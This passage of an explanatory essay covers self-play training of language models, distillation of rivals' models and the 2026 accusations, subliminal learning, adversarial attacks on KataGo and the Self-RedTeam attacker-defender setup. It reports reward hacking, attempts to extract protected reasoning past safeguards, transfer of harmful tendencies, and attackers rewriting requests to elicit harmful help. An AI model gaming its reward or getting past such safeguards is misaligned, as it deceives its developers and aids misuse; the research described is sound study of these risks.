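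The damage from wrong labels also may not show up in the solver's training reward, because that reward measures agreement with the solver's own majority answer. It can rise as the solver becomes more consistent without becoming more accurate. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) treats a growing gap between the majority-vote reward and the reward from true answers as a sign of reward hacking, which means earning more reward without doing the intended task better. A developer needs some true answers to measure that gap.

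A second cause is repetition. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of problems within one batch, so it misses repeats from earlier rounds and problems that differ only in their story. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits can require the same equations as one about cars and wheels. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether new R-Zero problems were equivalent to earlier ones. The share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84% over the rounds, even though R-Zero's repetition penalty was falling.

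Their system, R-Diverse, keeps a memory of past problems and penalises new ones that resemble them. It compares the skills that problems require by having another model turn each problem into a Python program with neutral variable names, then comparing the programs. The smaller model scored 52.6 after five rounds. Removing the memory lowered this by 3.0 points, and comparing wording instead of programs lowered it by 2.1. The problems also got harder while staying near even odds. The untrained base model solved 47.5% of the first round's problems but only 39.0% of the fifth's. GPT-4o still judged 53% of R-Diverse's latest problems to be repeats.

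The proposer may also learn to collect its reward without setting useful problems. *CS224R Final Report*, a student project at Stanford, trained a proposer to write number puzzles and gave it only a weak bonus for variety. The proposer settled on one hard difficulty level, and the solver's accuracy fell throughout training to an average of 40.5%. A stronger bonus raised this to about 51%, which only matched a baseline that generated puzzles uniformly without a trained proposer. In AZR, the proposer can instead drift towards trivial programs that return their input unchanged.

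### When a loop has nothing new to learn

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation. In a closed loop, the problems, solutions and checks all come from the same model's weights. Reworking a fixed source can't add information in the usual mathematical sense, however many problems the model produces.

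Despite this argument, R-Zero and AZR did improve at first, because a model can contain information it can't yet use. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A proposer can multiply two primes and set the product as a factoring problem whose answer it already knows. The solver may learn a method for factoring from such problems, even though the proposer only needed to multiply. Liu and colleagues argue that loops progress by exploiting this kind of gap between how hard a problem is to set and how hard it is to solve. If the gap is too small, the solver learns nothing, and if it is too large, the problems look like noise.

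They therefore measure learnable information, the part of the data that a particular model can capture as reusable patterns. A string of random digits has none, because no amount of study makes the next digit easier to predict. To estimate it, they train a model on the data and add up how much its predictions improve:

$$\sum_i \log_2\frac{P_M(Z_i)}{P_i(Z_i)}$$

Here $Z_i$ is the $i$-th token, $P_i$ is the model's prediction just before it first trains on that token, and $P_M$ is the fully trained model's prediction. If the model gives a token a probability of 1/8 at first and 1/2 at the end, that token contributes two bits.

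Liu and colleagues found that induction puzzles contained more learnable information than AZR's other two kinds. Stronger proposers also wrote richer puzzles. The amount that solvers extracted from them rose with the solver's size and then fell, perhaps because the largest models memorised the puzzles. During self-play, the learnable information fluctuated from round to round instead of growing. These were small experiments with a new measure that few others have tested, so they support the explanation but don't settle it.

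Wang and colleagues turn the idea into a warning signal. Their learnable information gain compares each round's data with the previous round's. They fine-tune a small language model, Pythia-160M, on the problems and answers from round $t-1$, then measure how hard it finds each round's text to predict. With $\bar\ell(D)$ as the average prediction error per token on data $D$, the gain is

$$C_t = \bar\ell(D_t) - \bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

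If the error is 2.0 on the old round and 2.3 on the new one, the gain is 0.3. A value near zero suggests that the new round mostly repeats the old. If the small model fitted the old data perfectly, the gain would equal

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) + H(P_t) - H(P_{t-1})$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new data's distribution $P_t$ differs from the old one. The other two give the change in entropy, or unpredictability.

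Despite its name, the measure doesn't check whether the new material is learnable. A round of random text would score highly, since the small model couldn't predict it. The formula can also score new problems too low, because they can differ from the old ones while becoming more like each other, and the two effects may cancel. Liu and colleagues' measure handles random text better, but it requires training a model on each round's data to see how much it learns.

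The signal still worked in Wang and colleagues' tests. They ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base and gave each version eight attempts at 500 mathematics problems it had not trained on. The gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked.

| Round | Accuracy per attempt | Problems with at least one correct attempt | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
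| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

By the end, the model solved fewer problems even with eight attempts, and it found fewer ways to solve them. The test marked an answer correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so some of the decline may come from changes in how the model wrote its answers. Wang and colleagues say the decline began in round 9, but accuracy had already dropped by almost 5 points in round 8, so the signal gave less warning than they claim.

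They report the same rise, plateau and fall in all six methods they ran for 15 rounds. These include AZR, whose answers are correct because a computer checks them, and R-Diverse, which keeps a memory of old problems and had kept improving in its own five-round test. Neither correct answers nor a memory of old problems seems to be enough to keep a loop improving indefinitely. Stopping each run when the gain stayed low for two rounds raised the average final accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3, within a point of the result of picking each run's best version afterwards. Stopping early prevents the losses but doesn't produce further progress.

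### Bringing in something from outside

SPICE, a system from 2025, has the proposer write problems based on documents from an outside collection. Liu and colleagues explain that this makes the proposer and solver usefully unequal, because the proposer has information the solver lacks. The proposer can also check its answers against the documents. But a fixed collection runs out too, so Liu and colleagues argue that the proposer should look for new documents based on what the solver currently gets wrong.

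*Dr. Zero* (2026) comes closer to this by connecting the models to a search tool. The proposer writes questions that may need several searches to answer, and it gets less reward for simple questions as the solver improves. But Liu and colleagues list Dr. Zero among the systems whose performance peaked early, then fell. Access to outside information doesn't help much if the proposer keeps using it in the same way.

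Wang and colleagues measured how much outside data helps. With their full method, which stops early and gives more weight to unfamiliar material, Qwen3-4B-Base reached an average mathematics score of 53.6. Adding outside examples after the stopping point raised the score to 55.7. The most useful examples resembled the problems the solver was getting wrong but differed from those it had already practised.

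The Stanford students saw a larger effect with their number puzzles. Replacing half of each batch with curated puzzles raised accuracy from about 51% to 58.3%, close to the 59.0% they got with ordinary reinforcement learning. None of their methods helped with puzzles that used five or six numbers instead of the three or four in training.

Executable environments are another remedy. SPADE writes its own interactive programs, extending AZR's approach from single answers to longer tasks. When the solver takes an action, the program determines what happens next, so the model can discover that its expectations were wrong. This feedback from outside the model can be valuable, judging by Tempo-Zero, where voting would have mislabelled about half of the questions. However, an interpreter can't supply new kinds of task. If the proposer only writes programs that sort lists, the solver will get correct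 feedback, but only about sorting lists.

A separate judge would be useful where no program can check the answer. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver, and again starts without outside data. A judge can do better than a vote if recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. But if the judge comes from the same base model, it may make the same mistakes as the solver. Liu and colleagues note that most self-trained checkers rely on the model's consistency or confidence, which doesn't guarantee that the checker improves along with the solver.

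### How much does the opposition contribute?

Experiments with an untrained proposer help separate the effect of practice on self-made problems from that of competition with a proposer that learns to find the solver's limits. The table splits the solver's improvement between these two effects. The R-Zero figures are for mathematics after one round, while AZR's cover a full run in coding and mathematics.

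| System | Gain with an untrained proposer | Extra gain from training the proposer | Share from training the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AZR, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6 | 1.4 | 20% |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.8 | 3.7 | 68% |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.7 | 1.5 | 36% |

Training the proposer helped in all three cases, but how much it helped varied widely. The AZR figure may understate the benefit, because the proposer and solver are the same network, so training the solver also changes the proposer. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that learning both roles at once causes some interference. In the Stanford project, a trained proposer with a strong variety bonus did no better than uniformly generated puzzles. A developer may not need a proposer model for a narrow puzzle with a simple scale of difficulty.

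Opposition therefore seems to help most in the first rounds, when it finds problems of the right difficulty among those the model can already write. Once those early gains run out, the evidence suggests that inputs from outside the contest matter more, such as correct answers from an interpreter and new material from documents or curated problems. None of these experiments varies both opposition and outside inputs over many rounds, so nobody can yet reliably estimate how much each contributes.

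A proposer from outside the solver's own family could supply both opposition and new information. Socratic-Zero, another 2025 system, comes close to this. It has a separate teacher model, which doesn't learn during training, write problems aimed at the solver's weaknesses. In Li and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored 56.1 in mathematics, compared with 54.7 for R-Zero and 56.5 for R-Diverse. The outside teacher helped about as much as R-Diverse's method of keeping better track of which problems the model had already set itself.

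## How much can a developer gain from a rival's model outputs?

In distillation, a teacher model supplies the answers that a proposer would leave the solver to find. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They can also distil a competitor's model by buying access and recording its replies. In 2026, distilling competitors' models became a subject of dispute between the United States and China.

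### What a worked answer contains

Suppose the teacher answers a question $x$ with $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$. Training adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. A token with a probability of 1/4 adds 2 bits to the sum, and one with a probability of 1 adds nothing.

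The result of a game, win or loss, carries at most one bit of information. If a worked solution has 5,000 tokens and averages 0.4 bits of surprise per token for the student model, it carries 2,000 bits. Much of that concerns wording and won't help the student solve problems, but if even 1% did, that would be 20 bits. The student also gets each correction at the step where it applies, much as AlphaGo Zero's search gave it a target for every move.

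The owner of a model can copy more from it than a competitor can. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained student models on the probabilities a teacher model gave to all the possible answers. If the teacher gives one word 60% and another 35%, the student learns that the second was also a good choice. A competitor usually sees only the chosen words. The leading American companies also hide their models' full chain of thought, so a competitor may get only the answer and a summary of the reasoning.

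### Skipping the search

Distillation is quick because someone else has already found the answers. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs 1,000 attempts on average for one success, or 5 million tokens at 5,000 tokens each. A developer who buys the finished solution needs only 5,000 tokens. If the model never succeeds, reinforcement learning has no success to reward. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) proposes a special kind of teacher to get around this problem.

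Microsoft AI (2026) used a slow method for its model MAI-Thinking-1, teaching it to reason through reinforcement learning without first training it on reasoning traces. The runs lasted thousands of steps. According to the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms now use more than half of their computing power for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

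The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a student can gain without this stage. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) recounts how, in January 2025, DeepSeek used its large reasoning model R1 to write about 800,000 worked solutions. It filtered them for correctness and readability, then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models to reproduce them. One small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

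DeepSeek's technical report on R1 compares reinforcement learning with distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. Reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 47.0% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Training the same base model on R1's solutions brought it to 72.6%. But DeepSeek was using its own model's outputs, not a rival's, and the comparison leaves out the cost of training R1. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that other comparisons of the two methods have given conflicting results, so it is unclear why a leading model's reasoning traces are so valuable.

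### Copying style and copying ability

Early attempts at imitation were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style without much of its knowledge. In more targeted tests, the training had brought them little or no closer to ChatGPT's level on tasks that the copied answers did not cover heavily.

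This finding doesn't apply to all imitation. R1's students improved on mathematics problems with definite answers, where a confident style earns no points. Their training material was also different, because R1's solutions included false starts and corrections. GameSmith's imitation stage also suggests that the reasoning matters, since the student got worse after copying a larger model's moves without the reasoning behind them.

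A small student model seems to hold a teacher's methods more easily than its facts. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* describes a Chinese model with three billion parameters that matches models over 200 times larger on some mathematics and coding tests. It solved 123 of 128 problems on the first try in programming contests held after its training ended, so it can't have memorised the answers. But it fell well behind on GPQA-Diamond, a science test that requires a lot of knowledge. Its developers used several kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, so these results aren't a test of imitation.

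### Can a student overtake its teacher?

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would only equal it, but developers can choose what to copy. Suppose the teacher solves a problem 20% of the time. If a developer collects 16 answers, the chance that at least one is correct is $1-0.8^{16}$, or about 97%. If a program can pick out the correct answers, the student can train on them, even though its teacher usually gets the problem wrong.

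The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student either, since explaining a known answer is easier than finding one. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* trained a seven-billion-parameter teacher to explain solutions it already had, rewarding it more when its explanation helped a student understand the solution. Students learned more from these explanations than from the reasoning traces of far larger models, and the explanations also worked for students larger than the teacher.

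A system that starts by imitating can later surpass its teachers, as AlphaGo Lee did when it learned from human play and then beat one of the best players. But to overtake its teacher, a student has to search for solutions the teacher doesn't have, and its developer has to take on the costs that distillation had avoided. Some American officials think copying leaves China permanently behind, which is too strong as a general rule. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, in an Associated Press report published as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

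### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories used services that resell access.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
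|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, using tools and computers |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and using tools |

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, a developer could start collecting outputs from a rival's improved model almost as soon as it came out.

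The alleged uses went beyond imitation. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Laboratories can also use a rival's model to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. Because these grades and tasks come from outside the student's own model family, they could supply some of the information that a closed self-training loop lacks.

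The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a laboratory gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 solutions it used to train the small models distilled from R1, though an exchange can be much longer or shorter than a training example. Anthropic claims that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but gives no measurement. It also uses the claim to argue for the chip export restrictions it has long supported.

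OpenAI made a similar accusation in a disclosure to a US House committee. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the disclosure describes DeepSeek employees writing code to access American models.

The US government went further on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and say it makes that development faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the extracted data.

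Some details of the advisory are inconsistent. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude 3.7, which came out after the original R1. The agencies may mean later updates to DeepSeek's models, which could explain Claude 3.7 but not GPT-5. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

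On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to obtain what it calls protected reasoning, the hidden record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. It said the attempts were not necessarily successful, and it didn't say how many of the users were linked to Moonshot.

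OpenAI reported in November that it had found several unauthorised campaigns during the year. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) says the company was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and repeats the attributions to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot.

### The replies, and what outsiders can check

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked them about the agencies' advisory.

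China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day. It called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies use worldwide, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also complained that American companies impose unfair geographic restrictions on their customers, according to *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Fudan University (2026) also describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American laboratories have recast as theft and a threat to national security.

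The ministry says American companies have distilled Chinese models too, and there is some support for this. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights, so using its outputs doesn't require false accounts. Even if distillation is common practice, that doesn't tell us whether Chinese companies got access by deception.

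Outsiders can't check that either. The American companies have the account records, and the Chinese companies know what they trained on, but neither group has published enough to settle the question. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

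The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes a test comparing models' outputs, in which a group from German research institutes, MATS Research and the security company Snyk gave open models 90 questions. When the researchers supplied the first few words of a closed model's hidden reasoning, Kimi K3's continuation was sometimes strikingly similar to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Thinking Machines' Inkling and a DeepSeek model didn't show this similarity to Claude, so not all reasoning models share it.

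The researchers nonetheless wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 might have learned the style from Claude conversations on the internet, or from chat logs that Moonshot bought. The test also can't show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude's outputs, since a model can copy a rival's phrasing without gaining much skill.

There is even less public evidence for the newest accusations. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that the claim is based largely on unnamed sources, and that nobody has published the server logs or training data that could confirm it.

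### How much the hidden reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, describes an internal study of how much more a student model learns if it sees the teacher's full reasoning. Every student began as the same pretrained model. Some trained on what customers normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools. Others also trained on the exact reasoning traces. The training material came from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI then tested the students' cybersecurity skills.

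After the first stage of training, in which the students imitated the teacher, those with exact traces generally did better. OpenAI then gave both groups further reinforcement learning, after which, OKDIARIO reports, the students with exact traces led only at the largest computing budget tested and trailed at smaller ones. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, these were inference budgets, which limit how much computation a model can use while answering. The students with exact traces may have trailed at smaller budgets because they had learned from long traces to reason at length and were cut off before they finished.

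OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the spread of cyberattack skills. But the results also suggest that a rival able to run its own reinforcement learning, as the companies named in these disputes are, can make up for much of the reasoning it can't see. Because the study compares two kinds of distillation, it can't show how much either group gained over a student with no teacher.

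OpenAI has made the traces harder to obtain. In its own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, about 8,640 of July's 16,000 requests would have succeeded against the original setup and 32 against the newer model. Real attackers may find methods that the tests missed, and anyone with an account can still get the ordinary answers.

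Anthropic says its new measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but warns that this may not last. It expects the measures to reduce its revenue by perhaps 5–7%. Sources cited by IBTimes UK say the restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI's models. Developers can also buy conversations from services whose users had legitimate access, which a model's owner can hardly detect. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

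### What a four-month lag can show

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Open models are those whose weights anyone can download, and many of the strongest come from China. The short lag may not be a reliable measure of distillation, though one might expect training a leading model independently to take longer.

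The estimate can't isolate the effect of distillation because other factors also affect the lag. Open developers shorten it by reading published research, hiring skilled people and making their own discoveries. They may also concentrate on the skills that benchmarks measure, which would make the lag look shorter than it is in ordinary use. A shortage of advanced chips lengthens the lag. Closed developers may also hold back finished models for months, so the lag between releases can differ from the lag between the models laboratories have built. Epoch's comparison also includes open models from outside China.

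A steady lag also wouldn't show how much a follower gains from copying. A follower that depended entirely on copying would stay a fixed distance behind the leader and would stop soon after the leader did. But an independent laboratory that started four months later and advanced at the same rate would show the same steady lag.

Hindustan Times puts China's lag in AI at three to six months and cites an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington that the lag could almost double without distillation. That would make distillation worth nearly three to six months of progress, a large benefit for a company trying to sell a competitive model. This is one analyst's estimate. It depends on a guess about what would have happened without distillation, and the article doesn't explain how he reached it.

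The new defences may provide a better test. If they work and distillation matters as much as Khan thinks, the lag should grow over the coming months. If the lag doesn't grow, Chinese developers may need American outputs less than the agencies claim, or they may have found other ways to get them. Better records of how much data still leaks would help tell these explanations apart.

### Why abilities can spread without the safeguards

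Many of a model's safeguards are outside the model itself, such as separate programs that check requests and answers, and bans on accounts that behave suspiciously. A student trained on the model's answers doesn't acquire these safeguards. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a student learns those refusals only if its training data includes them. Someone collecting useful solutions will mostly ask questions that the teacher answers, and can delete any refusals.

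A student can learn dangerous skills from harmless solutions. OpenAI gives the example of a student that trains on ordinary programming and defensive security work and acquires skills that also help with attacks. The teacher would refuse to use those skills for an attack, but the student may never have learned to refuse. Anthropic adds that if the student's weights are public, the risk spreads beyond any one government's control. The student's developer can add its own safeguards, but it has to choose to do so and pay for them.

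A model can sometimes pick up another model's dispositions by training on its outputs, even when those outputs don't mention them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, then had it write sequences of numbers. They trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

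This happened chiefly when the teacher and student shared a starting model. A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical argument shows why. Suppose the student has the starting weights, and the teacher differs from them by a small change $d$. If the matrix $J$ describes how small changes in the weights affect the outputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$. One training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

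$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top}Jd, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta = \eta\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Whatever the teacher's outputs are about, training on them therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it somewhat closer. If that change gave the teacher a preference for owls, training on numbers it generated can give the student some of the same preference. The argument doesn't hold when the two models start from different weights, because the same change in weights can affect each model quite differently.

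Competitors usually train their own starting models, so a student is unlikely to inherit a rival's caution or hidden flaws by this route. The exception is when both build on the same open model, as many developers do with Qwen.

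## Do AI attackers and defenders make each other stronger?

An attacker, like the main exploiters in AlphaStar's league, only has to find one weakness in its target, while an ordinary opponent has to play well against everyone it meets. The defender has the harder job because it has to remove every weakness. If a system has 100 weaknesses and training independently removes each with a probability of 99%, the chance of removing them all is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

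In an early form of this contest, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks against each other (*Generative Adversarial Nets*, 2014). The generator turns random numbers into artificial images and learns to fool the discriminator, which learns to tell them apart from real ones. These networks (GANs) became known for realistic pictures and for a failure called mode collapse. Since any image that passes as real counts as a success, the generator may keep producing a few that work and ignore the variety of real images. Attackers trained against language models can fail in the same way.

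### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. An attacker starts with random weights and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to be able to run that network on any position, but didn't need to see its weights.

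A beginner would lose every game against the finished KataGo, so the attacker practised first on early versions, then on later ones, and finally on versions that searched further ahead.

Training the first attacker took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip), or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead under the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules. This weakness was easy to fix. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while that could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new match.

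They then trained another attacker against the protected version. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo. The table shows its results against KataGo without the passing fix.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
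| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but it doesn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations per move. Running ten million would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

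The attacker plays Go badly. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs. This cycle fits poorly with the spinning-top picture of games, in which cycles should matter less as players get stronger. The experiments behind that picture probably did not include a program trained only to beat a single opponent.

Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, also learned the strategy from the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

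KataGo had become superhuman by playing against itself, but this left a weakness that a much weaker player could exploit. The attacker used a similar kind of network and training, and differed from KataGo mainly in its goal. Strategies that lose to good ordinary play tend to disappear from self-play, so KataGo gets little practice against them.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By the following May, the attacker won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move. The attacker still used a slightly different form of the ring attack.

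In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence after KataGo had practised for longer, and also tested two other defences. They trained new attackers or retrained old ones against each defended program.

| Defence | Renewed attack | KataGo's or the other defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
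| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Giving away stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Practice on ring positions worked well against the attacks that KataGo had seen but much less well against variations of them. One attacker found a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. But the defence did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the ring attacker that won 65% of its games against the December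 2023 version won 27% when KataGo used 65,536 simulations.

The nine-round defence resembles an arms race. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat every attacker from earlier rounds with a moderate amount of search, but the final attacker could still exploit it.

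A newly trained attacker, which had never played the versions of KataGo from the middle rounds, needed less than 5% of the final defender's computation to win 81% of games when KataGo ran 512 simulations. When KataGo ran 4,096, the attacker won only 4%. The nine rounds had therefore protected KataGo, but only when it had enough time to search.

The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might misjudge a ring that stretches across the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 simulations, and a retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 simulations.

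Tseng and colleagues conclude by elimination that self-play is a likely cause, having found that convolution isn't the cause, but they did not test another way of training. The network's design may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* proposes mixing convolutional and transformer layers to help Go programs handle such rings. Tseng and colleagues note that on ring positions, this kind of mixture was more robust than a purely convolutional network but still vulnerable.

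### KataGo in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). The head start was worth about 18 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Shin had studied KataGo for months. Before the match he said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible" (International Business Times Australia, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

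The match reports describe ordinary strong play and no ring trap, so Shin, the world's best player, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo by playing well. An expert who knew KataGo's weakness, however, had beaten an earlier version after giving it nine stones. Shin's result measures KataGo's general strength, but it is weak evidence of whether a new attacker could still beat it.

KataGo's developers have also released a transformer-based network. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the network gives significantly stronger analysis. But the vision transformer in the 2024 experiments was also vulnerable to attack, so changing the type of network may not have removed the vulnerability.

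### One language model in both roles

Language-model developers red team their own models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses before others do. Traditionally, they collect attacks, train the model to resist them, then look for new ones. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a system that combines these steps and in which one model learns both to attack and to defend.

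In each game, the attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. The aim is to get the defender either to help with something harmful or to refuse something harmless. A separate judge model decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the defender refused. The defender earns one reward for avoiding a harmful answer and another for refusing only when it should. If both have a size of 1, the results are:

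| Request | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −2 | +2 |
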